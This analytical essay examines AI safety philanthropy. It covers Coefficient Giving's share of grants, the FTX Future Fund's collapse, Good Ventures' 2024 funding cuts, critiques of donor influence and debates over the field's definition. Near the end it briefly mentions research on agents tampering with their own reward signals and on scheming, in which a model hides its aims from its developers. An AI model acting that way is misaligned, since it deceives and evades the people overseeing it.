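These funds still give researchers whom Coefficient has rejected a real second chance. Twelve part-time recommenders worked on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round, for example, and they may well like projects that Coefficient's staff would turn down. But if Moskovitz lost his fortune or changed his mind about AI, several of these budgets would shrink at once.

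Funding for small grants was weak for a couple of years. The Long-Term Future Fund, long the usual place for an unknown researcher to ask for $50,000, gave away $5 million to $6 million a year until 2024. Its public records show only $1.2 million in grants in 2025, and it closed in August 2026. A new fund has replaced it, and BlueDot has taken over much of the small-grant funding.

Manifund also runs a database called Trace, which by November 2026 covered $3.5 billion of AI safety funding from more than 800 funders. Most of those funders are tiny, so their number is a poor measure of how much the field depends on its largest ones. Manifund warns in its notes on the database that it uses best guesses for funders that don't report their donations, so the total is approximate.

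### What happened when the FTX Future Fund collapsed

The field has already lost one very large donor. At its launch, Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund promised to give at least $100 million in its first year, and possibly as much as $1 billion, according to Blockworks' *FTX Launches Philanthropic Fund With Plans To Deploy at Least $100M*. *EA Updates for April 2022* (2022), a newsletter for the movement, suggested that this would put the fund on a similar level to Open Philanthropy.

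The FTX Future Fund tried to spread out its grant decisions, although all the money still came from one fortune. *The Future Fund's Regranting Program* (2022) explained that large funders don't always know about the best opportunities, so the fund was giving 21 part-time grantmakers their own budgets. Most budgets ran from $250,000 to a few million dollars, to spend over about six months. These regrantors could back people whom the fund's own staff had never heard of.

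By 1 September 2022 the Future Fund had awarded $160 million, according to Fortune (2022). EA Forum's *Future Fund* puts its grants at only around $100 million. The figures may differ because the fund closed before paying everything it had awarded. Only part of either sum was for AI safety. One of the larger awards, $10 million, went to HelixNano, a vaccine start-up.

On 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, the staff of the FTX Future Fund resigned. They wrote that the fund would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised. Some recipients had already hired people or left jobs because they expected the money. The news organisation ProPublica, which had a grant from a separate Bankman-Fried family foundation, Building a Stronger Future, also learned that the payments it expected in April 2023 and April 2024 were on hold.

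Grantees who had already been paid were also at risk, because the people running a bankruptcy can try to recover payments for creditors. The Alignment Research Center, a safety non-profit, decided to return a $1.25 million grant on moral grounds. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, later agreed to pay about $27 million to the bankruptcy estate.

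AI safety research survived FTX's collapse mainly because it had a bigger funder, Open Philanthropy, which invited applications from people who had lost FTX money and could afford to support the ones it liked best. If Coefficient had disappeared in 2025, the other funders on Manifund's list would have had to give 3.6 times as much as they did to keep the total unchanged. On the 2026 estimates, they would need to give about 2.2 times as much, assuming the OpenAI Foundation helped.

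### Governments, companies and the foundations behind AI ethics

Britain has probably done the most to put public money into the field. Its AI Security Institute began in 2023 as a taskforce with £100 million of government funding. The institute tests advanced models and runs the Alignment Project, a grant programme for outside researchers. The project started in July 2025 with more than £15 million, and the institute said the total had reached £27 million (roughly $35 million) when it announced the first 60 grants. Only part of that is public money, since the backers also include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Schmidt Sciences. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation run AI Forge, which offers universities awards of about $1.5 million each.

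The AI companies' outside giving is fairly easy to see. Their joint AI Safety Fund, started in 2023 with a little over $10 million, now appears to be winding down. Nvidia, the chipmaker, promised British safety and security researchers computing power worth $250 million over five years.

AI companies' spending on their own safety teams is much harder to estimate, because people disagree about which work counts as safety. If an engineer trains a chatbot to refuse requests for bomb recipes, the company would call that safety, but a sceptic would call it quality control because the company needs it before it can sell the product. Similar arguments arise over security, content filters and the computing power for experiments. Pay for safety work at these companies is very high, and Coefficient complains that some people it tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year there.

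Work on AI's present-day harms has its own donors. In October 2025 ten foundations, including MacArthur, Ford and Omidyar Network, announced a coalition called Humanity AI and pledged $500 million over five years. Its concerns extend beyond AI ethics to jobs, education and democracy, and AI ethics also has other funders. The pledge averages $100 million a year from all ten foundations combined, about a quarter of what Coefficient gave to AI safety in 2025.

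By that measure, Müller and Spielkamp have a point about outsized resources. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) instead compares AI safety with climate change. It estimates that donors gave $9 billion to $15 billion to fight climate change in 2023, about 20 times what they gave to AI safety the following year. Grant totals alone can't settle whether AI safety gets too much or too little, because that depends on how the risks from AI compare with those from climate change.

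Coefficient's estimate also implies that philanthropists gave $450 million to $750 million to AI safety in 2024, a twentieth of the climate figure. Coefficient's $168 million would then be only 22 to 37 percent of the total, hardly a dominant share. The most likely explanation is that the two figures use different definitions and that the $168 million leaves out policy work. A percentage for "the field" is meaningful only if the numerator and denominator count the same things.

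### The largest funder's share

Manifund's 2025 figures are at least roughly comparable across funders. Coefficient's $409 million is 72 percent of the $566 million total. Replacing that figure with Coefficient's own $351 million lowers its share to 69 percent. Both percentages are probably slightly too high because the total omits Astralis, which has no separate figure for 2025.

Adding government and company spending requires assumptions. The table below uses invented figures for both, only to show how much the answer can change. It puts government spending on AI safety in 2025 at $100 million. For companies, it uses 500 safety staff in the low case and 2,000 in the high case, at $1 million per person for pay and computing power.

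| What "the field" includes | Total for 2025 | Coefficient's share |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropic grants (partly estimated) | $566 million | 72% |
| Philanthropy and governments (assumed $100 million) | $666 million | 61% |
| The same, plus companies (low case, $500 million) | $1.17 billion | 35% |
| The same, plus companies (high case, $2 billion) | $2.67 billion | 15% |

When government and company spending is counted, Coefficient goes from dominating the field to being one funder among several, although its grants haven't changed. Government spending makes little difference unless the assumed figure is badly wrong. Company spending makes a very large difference, and it is the figure outsiders know least about. Coefficient's share falls below half once governments and companies together spend more than about $250 million a year on safety, a threshold that doesn't depend on estimates of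 what they actually spend. The large laboratories could easily exceed that amount between them if safety work is defined generously.

The first row is the most relevant to a researcher who wants to work independently of the AI companies, because the money those companies spend on their own staff isn't available to outsiders. The company rows are more useful for estimating how much safety work is done in total, or for seeing who decides what most safety researchers work on. Critics who say that effective altruist donors control AI safety are close to the truth about the non-profits but probably wrong about the laboratories, at least as far as money goes.

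Coefficient, the largest grantmaker, got four-fifths of its money across all causes in 2025 from Good Ventures, the largest donor. If the same share held for its AI money, the couple behind Good Ventures paid for about 58 percent of philanthropic AI safety grants.

Coefficient's share of philanthropic funding for AI safety drops to 54 percent in the 2026 estimates, even though its own giving more than doubles. The OpenAI Foundation accounts for almost half of that drop. If the foundation is excluded because its wealth is a stake in one of the companies that need watching, Coefficient's share is 62 percent.

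A funder's share of the whole field's funding can hide how much each organisation depends on it. Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, proposes a better test, which is whether anyone else could become an organisation's majority funder if its main funder withdrew. Lewars, who runs an advisory firm for large donors and declares a conflict of interest, thinks that often nobody could. He also writes that Coefficient gives at least ten times as much as almost any other AI safety funder. That was true of most of them in 2025, but Longview gave about a seventh as much as Coefficient.

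Epoch AI and Resolution both depend on Coefficient. Epoch AI's *Support Us* page lists gifts from Coefficient totaling $47.8 million since June 2022, and two from the Survival and Flourishing Fund totaling $646,000. Coefficient is Resolution's only funder for now, though Resolution hopes to raise money from a mixture of sources later.

FAR.AI, a research non-profit that secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025, has a wider range of funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology among its principal supporters. These funders are not fully independent of one another, since the Georgetown centre has received money from Coefficient.

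Lewars concedes that splitting up the money would have drawbacks. Experienced grantmakers are scarce, so new foundations might hire them away from Coefficient and end up with the same opinions. With more funders, a harmful project is also more likely to find one who is too optimistic about it. He answers that this is a reason to have a few large, professional funders who share their assessments, and that a single dominant funder can also make a harmful grant and has no peers to dissuade it.

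Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, defends the role of private money. When Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, asked him whether groups like Redwood would exist without philanthropy, Berger replied that this infrastructure "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". He said that governments now have safety institutes but have struggled to keep staff, and that companies shouldn't regulate themselves.

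Berger is probably right that the work needed philanthropists in the early years, when hardly anyone else was funding it. This is less obvious now, because governments and companies have budgets of their own, although neither would be an ideal sponsor for an organisation that investigates AI companies and may want to criticise government policy. Even if the work still needs philanthropists, most of the money doesn't have to come from one couple, and relying on them is more dangerous if the work would vanish without donors.

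Coefficient doesn't dispute this. It has described itself and Good Ventures as "a concentrated share" of philanthropic funding for AI safety, and has said that other funders could correct its blind spots. Many of its main grantees want each funder to supply less than half of their budget, so a dollar from another donor can let them accept another dollar from Good Ventures. Coefficient estimates that it can usually point new donors to grants two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar Good Ventures spends on AI safety. Few donors had taken up the offer by the summer of 2026. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (July 2026) reported that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, all the big funders had been in the field for a long time.

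## How do a few donors shape what researchers work on?

Large donors to AI safety can usually influence what researchers study without giving them direct instructions. They publish lists of topics they would like to fund, pay for courses and fellowships, and ask people they trust who does good work. These decisions affect who enters the field and which projects they can afford to do. Much of the field's career advice, training and discussion also goes through organisations that the same donors support.

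### From a campus group to a grant

Suppose a computer science student goes to a talk by her university's AI safety group, mostly because a friend is going, then likes the people and joins their reading course. Shazeda Ahmed, a UCLA researcher who studies the AI safety community, said on *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink that recruits tend to come from computer science, engineering, mathematics, statistics, physics and philosophy. They read much the same books, she said: Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Toby Ord's *The Precipice* and MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*.

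The student then looks for career advice from 80,000 Hours, which has a job board sorted by cause. Ahmed noticed that the board listed jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the British government as ways to reduce the risk from AI. An insider complained in *AI safety undervalues founders* that 80,000 Hours and similar outlets favour researchers over people who start organisations, which may make the student more likely to picture herself writing papers.

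An aspiring AI safety researcher may start posting on LessWrong, where she doesn't have to wait for peer review. Established researchers comment on her posts, and some remember her name. She also reads forecasts that AGI is three to five years away. If she believes them, a three-month fellowship looks much better than a six-year doctorate. She might also enter a prize competition, where the sponsor chooses the problem and she is paid only if she wins.

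A hypothetical AI safety researcher gets a fellowship, and her mentor suggests a project close to the mentor's own research. When the fellowship ends, she answers a funder's open call for proposals, rewriting her idea to fit one of the topics the funder wants. The grantmaker has never met her but knows her mentor, who recommends her, and she gets the grant.

Nobody gave her an order, her mentor recommended her honestly, and the grantmaker was right to ask someone who had seen her work. But a student who found the reading course unconvincing would probably have left long before the grant, and would have had no mentor to recommend them.

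A small difference at each step can add up. The table below follows 1,280 hypothetical students. At each step, half of those who worry that AI could cause human extinction continue, compared with a quarter of the sceptics.

| Stage | Worried | Sceptical | Share worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hear about the group | 256 | 1,024 | 20% |
| Join the reading course | 128 | 256 | 33% |
| Go to a conference | 64 | 64 | 50% |
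| Do a fellowship | 32 | 16 | 67% |
| Get a grant | 16 | 4 | 80% |

The share of worried students in the group rises from a fifth to four-fifths, although nobody has changed their mind. This can happen without the funders rejecting anyone for being sceptical, because people who think a problem is imaginary have little reason to spend a summer on it.

Persuasion could produce the same twenty grantees. If funders had picked twenty students at random, about four would have been worried and sixteen sceptical, and the courses might then have convinced twelve of the sceptics. An observer who met only the grantees couldn't tell which had happened. (Persuasion wouldn't be sinister in itself, either. People also leave a good epidemiology course more worried about epidemics.)

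### What Ahmed and her colleagues found

Ahmed wrote the best-known study of these channels with Klaudia Jaźwińska, Amy Winecoff, Archana Ahlawat and Mona Wang, whom Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, lists as her colleagues. The study appeared in the same special issue of *First Monday* as Gebru and Torres's TESCREAL paper.

They asked how the AI safety community develops and maintains itself through its social, intellectual and organisational practices. They called it an "epistemic community", meaning a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. They began in 2022 with the people and organisations that the FTX Future Fund was backing. They then examined four sites where the community does its work: web forums and career advice (treated as one site), AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

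Ahmed and her colleagues' main finding was that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. For instance, someone who reads a forecast on a forum can be persuaded to change careers, find a job through the career service, write a paper, and post it on the forum, where it gives the next reader another reason to join. They also found that members had spread through technology companies, universities and policy organisations, where they could keep influencing debates about AI. They thought the Future Fund's grants had strengthened the community and widened its influence, but observed that the community remained strong after the fund collapsed.

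Ahmed is blunter about money in the podcast, where she doubts that these ideas would have reached the public so fast without hundreds of millions of dollars in philanthropy. She says the community's funders also helped set up a $20 million pool of grants through the US National Science Foundation, which brought the subject into ordinary university research. But she describes most of the people she has interviewed as very earnest. Some don't consider themselves effective altruists or longtermists, and many seem to want a place to discuss these worries without stigma.

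The study is good evidence that the channels exist and connect with one another, but much weaker evidence about how strong they are. Starting from one donor's grants is a sensible way to find that donor's network, but it is likely to miss safety researchers who never needed the network. The study also largely left out AI ethics and other neighbouring communities, so it can't show whether AI safety is more closed than other small fields, many of which also have favourite books, prizes and a few people who know everyone. Description alone also can't show what the same researchers would have done without the money, which would require a comparison group.

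The special issue was not a neutral setting, since its editors, as Hendrix quotes them, regarded shaping discourse about the AI industry as "itself a form of power". That doesn't make the description wrong, and much of it would be familiar to people in AI safety, who built these programmes to recruit researchers.

### Fear of offending funders

Some of the sharpest complaints about donors came from people who depended on them. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) criticised the dominant approach to studying existential risk. Carla Zoe Cremer was then at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, and Luke Kemp was at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

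Cremer and Kemp called the dominant approach to existential risk "techno-utopian". On this view, a technologically mature future could contain enormous value, much of it in the lives of posthumans. Failing to reach that future would be an existential catastrophe, so people now alive have an overwhelming duty to prevent that failure. Cremer and Kemp pointed out that if humanity lived sustainably and fairly for another billion years without major technological progress, Bostrom's definition would still count this as an existential catastrophe, as it would count extinction in a nuclear war.

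They thought few people would share this outlook, and that a field making recommendations for all of humanity shouldn't rely on it. They wanted researchers to study the causes of extinction separately from the ethics of the far future, to bring in people with other views, and to let the public deliberate about policy.

A footnote in Cremer and Kemp's paper lists some of the field's patrons. Open Philanthropy had given more than $14 million to Cremer's institute, and Jaan Tallinn had co-founded Kemp's. Cremer and Kemp wrote that the techno-utopian view seemed to appeal to key funders, and gave Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive, as an example. They also found that Bostrom's two main papers on existential risk had 1,046 citations between them, while a 2018 paper that proposed a different framework had 24. This comparison exaggerates the gap because Bostrom's papers,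 from 2002 and 2013, had longer to gather citations. It also can't show whether funders made Bostrom's ideas popular or came to the field because they already liked them.

In *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Cremer (2021) wrote that some reviewers, often senior scholars, had tried to stop her and Kemp from publishing their paper, largely because they feared that criticising central figures would cost people their funding from Open Philanthropy and similar sources. She added, "We don't know if these concerns are warranted." Other reviewers disagreed with the paper but improved it. By her account, she and Kemp went through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers, and lost friends, collaborators and mentors.

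Several funders denied this in replies to her post. MacAskill offered to help find money for serious critiques of effective altruism and longtermism. One grantmaker promised not to hold such criticism against its authors or their institutions, and another commenter wrote that whoever had warned of retaliation did not speak for Open Philanthropy. The manager of EA Funds, which makes smaller grants, said he was interested in funding criticism.

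Other readers thought the paper had met resistance because it wasn't very good. One complained that it tried to cover too much and often asserted its claims instead of arguing for them. He or she also asked what "tried to prevent" meant and whether anyone had threatened to withdraw funding. Both questions are fair, because Cremer's post doesn't describe an actual threat. But the same reader thought funders had a responsibility to limit the reach of wrong and harmful arguments, and several others objected strongly to that. A junior researcher who saw the exchange could reasonably have felt less reassured than the funders intended.

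Cremer and Kemp (2024) eventually published the paper as a chapter in an academic anthology, and there is no sign that a donor tried to suppress it. The episode is evidence that senior people feared donors and passed that fear on to junior colleagues. A donor can't easily correct this, because there is no decision to reverse.

Doing EA Better, a critique of more than 20,000 words published in January 2023, made the charge much broader. About ten effective altruists, most of whom worked on existential risk, wrote it anonymously. They said they feared for their careers.

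The authors criticized the term "value-aligned", which people in the movement use for colleagues and applicants who share its aims. They thought it had come to mean accepting a whole package of views, including longtermism, utilitarianism and the techno-utopian approach. They also distinguished shallow criticism, which suggests a technical adjustment in the movement's own language, from deep criticism, which questions its basic methods or its prominent figures. They thought the movement was very good at accepting shallow criticism, but that people who offered deep criticism risked never getting another grant.

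The critics thought applicants had reason to doubt funders who said they welcomed dissent, though without accusing the funders of lying. The critics said grantmakers had similar backgrounds and opinions, had close social ties to the main scholars, and sometimes dismissed scientific work because the people doing it weren't value-aligned. Because the few funders all knew each other, word of one dissenting application might spread to the rest.

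Their best example was an entry in a 2022 contest for criticism of the movement. Its author, also writing under a pseudonym, warned about the ethical and political risks of taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as Bankman-Fried. The entry did not win a prize, and FTX went bankrupt a few months later. This is embarrassing for the judges, but it is easier to warn that a donor is a risk than to know that he is a fraud, and most contest entries lose.

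When a critic asked for examples of work that fear had prevented, the authors replied that they could point to few because the critiques had never been published. That is probably true, but it means a lack of examples can't count against their claim. Anonymous reports can show that some people censor themselves, but not how many do or whether the grantmakers would have punished them.

The critics' structural proposals made little progress at first. Cremer had asked the movement to break up its big funding bodies, protect whistleblowers, make funding decisions transparent and give ordinary members some control over grants. After FTX failed, another insider wrote in *If EA community building could be net negative, what follows* that they were surprised by how little public discussion there had been of adopting these proposals.

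### Who judges the applications

A later critic worried more about inexperience than ideology. In 2025 the former head of the Center for AI Policy, a group that lobbied the US Congress for AI safety laws, looked up the backgrounds of the AI safety grantmakers at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The critic couldn't find anyone who had been a grantmaker at a traditional foundation. Six had done other work at mainstream charities, including one who spent a decade as a chief development officer, a job that involves raising money rather than deciding who should get it.

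Grantmakers had usually done some safety research and then run a small effective altruist project. The critic also counted four people with an academic style of thinking for every political advocate on the grantmaking teams, and thought this might explain why funders kept paying for AI policy research. In the critic's view, the field already had a dozen good ideas that nobody was lobbying for. People may find it easier to see the value of work like their own, and friendships with researchers could make this worse.

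Inexperience would matter less if grantmakers could learn from their results. Funders of malaria programmes can check whether malaria fell, whereas funders of a paper on AI policy can count its citations. But a much-cited paper may do nothing to prevent a catastrophe, and if one does occur, it will be too late to improve the next round of grants. AI safety grantmakers could therefore become more confident over ten years of work without getting any better at judging which grants help.

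One critic, who had spent five years helping American counties award grants for homelessness services, wanted AI safety funders to borrow the counties' methods. The counties published a scoring sheet in advance. A rehousing programme, for example, could earn up to three points for enrolling its clients in health insurance and up to eight for providing as many apartments as it had promised. Independent judges assessed what couldn't be measured, and the final scores were public. Under the critic's proposal, a grantmaker could overrule the score but would have to explain why in writing.

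The critic showed a draft to the five funders. Some corrected details, but the critic thought none of them undermined the main claim. The critic had an interest in the outcome, having run a group that received grants without ever learning what its donors expected of it. But anyone can check the résumés, and the argument about feedback doesn't depend on who makes it.

Scoring sheets would make it harder for a grantmaker to favour a friend, but they wouldn't reduce the donors' influence over research topics and could easily increase it. If the criteria were published, applicants would know what to propose, and a strange idea that fit none of the categories would score badly. Grantmakers with wider experience, or more funders with different criteria, would do more to reduce the donors' influence.

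### What Good Ventures stopped funding in 2024

The clearest case of a donor's preferences changing what researchers could do had little to do with AI safety. Good Ventures had made over $1.7 billion in grants across several causes by August 2022, according to its EA Forum page. On 14 June 2024, Open Philanthropy's Alexander Berger relayed an announcement that Good Ventures would stop funding some of those causes.

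Good Ventures said the cuts came to less than 5 percent of its annual grantmaking and less than 10 percent of any one focus area. It attributed them to its leaders' limited time and energy. They had added new causes quickly and wanted to concentrate on fewer strategies that they found more convincing. The foundation didn't claim that the grantees' work was poor, and it conceded that it was probably leaving significant opportunities unfunded.

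The announcement didn't list the causes. Berger said Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore research on whether digital minds could deserve moral consideration, but Good Ventures wouldn't fund it. People who followed the cuts identified other areas, including the welfare of wild animals and of farmed invertebrates such as shrimp and insects.

In the forum discussion that followed, Dustin Moskovitz gave reasons that the official statement had left out. Unusual grants risked bad publicity, but defending them also used up his energy, attention and political influence, which he had less of to spare than money. He still wasn't convinced that insects should take priority over chickens, cows and pigs. He disliked discovering that he had paid for a platform for someone he loathed, and he no longer trusted Open Philanthropy's judgement enough to leave all such decisions to its staff.

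A reader suggested that Moskovitz could endow an independent organisation and let it take responsibility for strange grants. Moskovitz had once proposed this himself, but his team told him the public would blame him anyway. As an example, he said people in San Francisco held him responsible for supporting a controversial district attorney he hadn't voted for. In 2019 he had funded a group's unrelated work, and the group later supported the attorney.

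Oliver Habryka of LessWrong told Moskovitz that the decision would discourage people from exploring unpopular ideas. Moskovitz agreed with Habryka that his choices had produced "a chilling effect", said he hadn't intended one, and promised to try to reduce it. Habryka also said that he had spent years building grant programmes to attract other donors, and that Open Philanthropy had declined to fund them and discouraged him from working on them. When another participant asked why it should have funded programmes that Tallinn was already backing, Habryka conceded that the refusal wasn't crazy. Moskovitz, who also wanted more donors, accepted much of the responsibility for the lost time.

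The cuts affected Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. Good Ventures had supported much of its recent work on invertebrates and wild animals, including publications on the welfare of farmed shrimp and insects. Another donor, the Navigation Fund, agreed to sustain the insect work through 2026, but other projects on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure funding. Rethink Priorities also thought it had lost significant funding for research on digital sentience and had replaced only part of it.

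This comes close to testing Gebru's claim about research agendas, because a funder left and some of the work it had paid for was suddenly in danger. The researchers' interest in wild animals presumably hadn't changed between May and July. Work that had a second funder continued, as it did after FTX's collapse.

In this case, a donor's preference, rather than effective altruists' method for ranking causes, stopped full-time specialists at Open Philanthropy from funding the research on digital minds that they wanted to support. The cuts are also weak evidence about whether donors punish scepticism about AI risk, because most of the topics that lost money were ones outsiders would consider even stranger than AI risk.

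By October 2025, Good Ventures was again open to funding work on digital minds and would consider, case by case, a few other areas it had excluded. A researcher who had left the subject in 2024 for lack of funding couldn't have known this would happen.

### Open Philanthropy's reply

Five months after the cuts, Luke Muehlhauser, whose team at Open Philanthropy dealt with AI governance and policy, wrote a short forum post as lukeprog (2024), in *lukeprog's Quick takes*. He wrote that Open Philanthropy turned down the vast majority of opportunities for many different reasons, and that most of the guesses he had heard about particular refusals were wrong. Often, he said, the staff thought a project was important but that someone else should fund it, or they were busy with other things that quarter.

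He also disputed that grantees had to agree with Open Philanthropy. He said it had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with it about basic premises, including some who doubted that AI poses a catastrophic risk. Grantees, he said, often argued with one another and sometimes advocated nearly opposite policies. He said they also criticised AI companies, and he later posted a list of examples. He corrected the list after readers found that it included two journalists whom Open Philanthropy had never funded.

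The fact that some sceptics of AI risk get funded is strong evidence that funding doesn't simply depend on loyalty. It is weaker evidence against the worry in Doing EA Better, because doubting AI risk is different from attacking the funder's methods or its main donor. A critic of Muehlhauser's post made a similar distinction, guessing that Open Philanthropy's staff would happily work with people who criticised them, but that criticising Moskovitz in public could hurt an applicant's chances with Good Ventures. The critic gave no example of this happening.

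Muehlhauser emphasised that his organisation regularly advised more than twenty donors besides Good Ventures. In the past year, it had directed tens of millions of dollars of their money to groups working on global catastrophic risks, including some that Good Ventures had dropped. If an application was strong but unsuitable for Good Ventures, his team would recommend it to other donors, who were independent and declined most of these recommendations.

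When donors hear about projects from the same advisers, an applicant can reach many of them with one application, but one unfavourable opinion may reach them too, or at least prevent a recommendation. Twenty such donors are less diverse than twenty who look for projects themselves.

The critic thought Muehlhauser was overstating the size of the alternatives, and estimated that Good Ventures still supplied about 95 percent of the money Open Philanthropy influenced across all causes. Muehlhauser said this was false. Other donors gave $100 million or more in 2024, so if Good Ventures gave roughly $600 million a year, as the critic assumed, its share would be at most 86 percent. The critic's estimate could be right only if the other donors would have made most of their grants without Open Philanthropy's influence. Even at 86 percent, an applicant whom Good Ventures wouldn't fund was competing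 for a much smaller pool.

One could answer all these complaints by saying that a new field always depends on its first funders, who have to choose something. Artificial intelligence is an example. Ahmed pointed out on Overthink that John McCarthy said he coined the term when he wanted money from the Rockefeller Foundation, and she takes this as evidence that AI was a marketing term from the start. Few people would now reject all of computer vision because of what appealed to a foundation in the 1950s.

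This is a good defence of the early grants, when the alternative to a narrow field was probably no field at all. Like Berger's defence of private money, it is weaker a decade later. AI soon had other funders, mainly the US military. Universities would normally give a young field some independence, but they can't take over all of this work either. As Transformer noted, less than a decade ago an academic could train a language model on a few graphics processors. Now experiments on the most capable systems need a company's cooperation or a rich donor's money.

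### Changed minds or like-minded people

Donors could have filled the field with people who share their outlook by choosing those who already held it, by persuading others, or by making dissenters keep quiet. The evidence for the first is good. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the early users of LessWrong were writing about the danger years before Open Philanthropy had an AI programme. Muehlhauser says he has believed since 2010 that building superintelligence in anything like current conditions would probably kill or severely disempower everyone. If his recollection is accurate, the salary he started receiving later can't have caused that belief.

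There is also decent evidence that donors' influence discourages people from voicing criticism under their own names, even when it doesn't change their opinions. Cremer reported that some effective altruists privately agreed with her arguments but asked her not to attach their names to them, and *Doing EA Better* was published anonymously.

Some insiders think donors cause groups to keep quiet about extinction itself. In another forum debate, one participant complained that groups funded by Open Philanthropy were playing down extinction to seem respectable and reach more people. This participant thought the groups could safely be franker, because they and the funder privately agreed about the goal and there were perhaps 200 people in the world whom Open Philanthropy would be enthusiastic about funding to lead this work. Another replied that groups sometimes avoided the subject because they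 didn't trust effective altruist funders to keep supporting them and had to attract other money. If either is right, outsiders who judge by public statements will underestimate how much these groups worry about extinction.

The case for persuasion is weaker. The second participant thought that incentives changed what people believed as well as what they did. In this account, people come to believe what is convenient for their funding, boards choose leaders who suit the funders, and those who care about other goals get frustrated and leave. This is plausible, but only the first of these effects involves anyone changing their mind. Ahmed cites a more specific argument by Mollie Gleiberman, a graduate student, who thinks that effective altruism publicly promotes widely appealing causes, such as animal welfare and preventing pandemics, but that its core beliefs, about AI and the far future, are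 more contestable. If newcomers join for those causes and come to hold the core beliefs, the movement has changed their views. Ahmed wonders how many recruits notice the difference.

Events also change researchers' minds. *From paperclips to bombs* used a text classifier to measure how the AI safety community wrote about different kinds of risk over time. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, the discussion shifted significantly towards more tangible risks, and the release of GPT-4 had a smaller effect in the same direction. Most authors wrote about the full range of risks, so the shift didn't come from a separate group.

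ChatGPT came out the same month FTX went bankrupt, so the community lost a huge donor and saw a vivid example of AI progress at almost the same time. Timing alone can't show which event caused the shift toward writing about tangible risks. ChatGPT is still the better explanation, because losing the Future Fund gave nobody an obvious reason to write more about those risks, and the second, smaller shift coincided with the release of another model.

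Fellowship programmes could test fairly cheaply whether they change people's views on AI risk. They turn away many applicants, and those who just miss a place are probably much like those who just get one. A programme could survey both groups when they apply and again three years later. If the groups started with similar views and those who got in became more worried, the fellowship or the career it led to had probably changed their minds. If both groups ended up equally worried, the programme had mostly chosen people who were already heading that way.

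## Has the field's research agenda become too narrow?

Critics who call AI safety narrow may mean that it covers too few topics, uses too few methods, or has too few kinds of people doing and checking the work. A field can be narrow in one of these ways and broad in another. Particle physicists, for example, study questions about the whole universe but rely on a few enormous machines. Similarly, courses and grants that attract like-minded people don't necessarily make a field narrow, because people who share an outlook can still study very different things.

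### Where the field draws its boundary

The range of topics in AI safety depends on how the field is defined. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe three definitions. The Safety Conception is the literal one and covers any work to reduce harm from AI. The Catastrophic Conception covers only work on catastrophic harm from future systems. The Engineering Conception covers only work that uses the methods of safety engineering, such as listing the ways a system could fail and estimating how likely each one is.

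The choice affects what researchers read, whom they work with and which of them politicians consult. It can also change what a law requires, as *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) shows by comparing two American documents. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights treated discrimination as a safety problem, while a 2024 California bill dealt mainly with models that might cause mass casualties or huge financial losses, so a model could meet either standard without meeting the other.

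Harding and Kirk-Giannini favour the Safety Conception, partly because much of the field's central work has no special connection to catastrophe. A language model produces both hate speech and instructions for making bombs because its training text contained them. A method for stopping one may well stop the other.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini also worry about gatekeeping. Suppose two teams run the same experiment on a current model, but only one claims that the result should carry over to future, more dangerous systems. On the Catastrophic Conception, only that team has done safety research. Researchers who already believe in the danger are the most likely to make this claim, although others can make it to get a grant. Harding and Kirk-Giannini therefore want funders to consider research that isn't presented as a way to reduce catastrophic risk, and they want AI companies to stop keeping separate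 "ethics" and "safety" teams.

One objection is that work on catastrophic risk would then lose its priority. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that it would lose only its automatic priority and would have to compete with other projects on how much harm it prevents, though they suspect it wouldn't win.

This reply depends on the assumption that somebody can judge the competition fairly. Nobody can measure how much a paper lowers the risk of a catastrophe, so judges who wanted evidence of merit would tend to reject work on catastrophic risk even if it deserved to win. The Catastrophic Conception protects such work from that bias, but also from fair competition.

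### What safety researchers publish

Published papers are the most direct evidence of whether safety researchers study only extinction. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two large academic databases for AI or machine learning papers whose titles, abstracts or keywords contained words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They added papers by following citations from 11 influential works. From 2,783 candidates, they kept 383 whose stated motivation included a need for safe AI and whose lessons applied beyond one narrow use.

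Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the AI safety papers they reviewed into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as blurred or mislabelled images that cause a classifier to fail. Other groups covered problems such as poor monitoring, badly specified systems and deliberate attacks. The few papers that directly discussed existential risk were in the smallest group, on undesirable behaviour, which also covered agents that tamper with their own reward signals. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh concluded that AI safety continues a long tradition of making technology reliable, and that people who don't believe in existential risk from AI should feel welcome in the field.

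The search terms partly explain this result. "Robust" is a common word in machine learning, and many people who use it don't consider themselves part of an AI safety community.

Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro used a much stricter definition of safety in *Whose Safety?*. They had language models sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences, published between 2020 and 2025, and counted only work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems as safety. They classed ordinary robustness research separately. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 35 percent were about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), 19 percent about red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and 18 percent about alignment training. Only 28 papers, or 1.3 percent, were mainly about AI control, dangerous capabilities, biological risks or scheming, in which a model hides its real aims from its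 developers.

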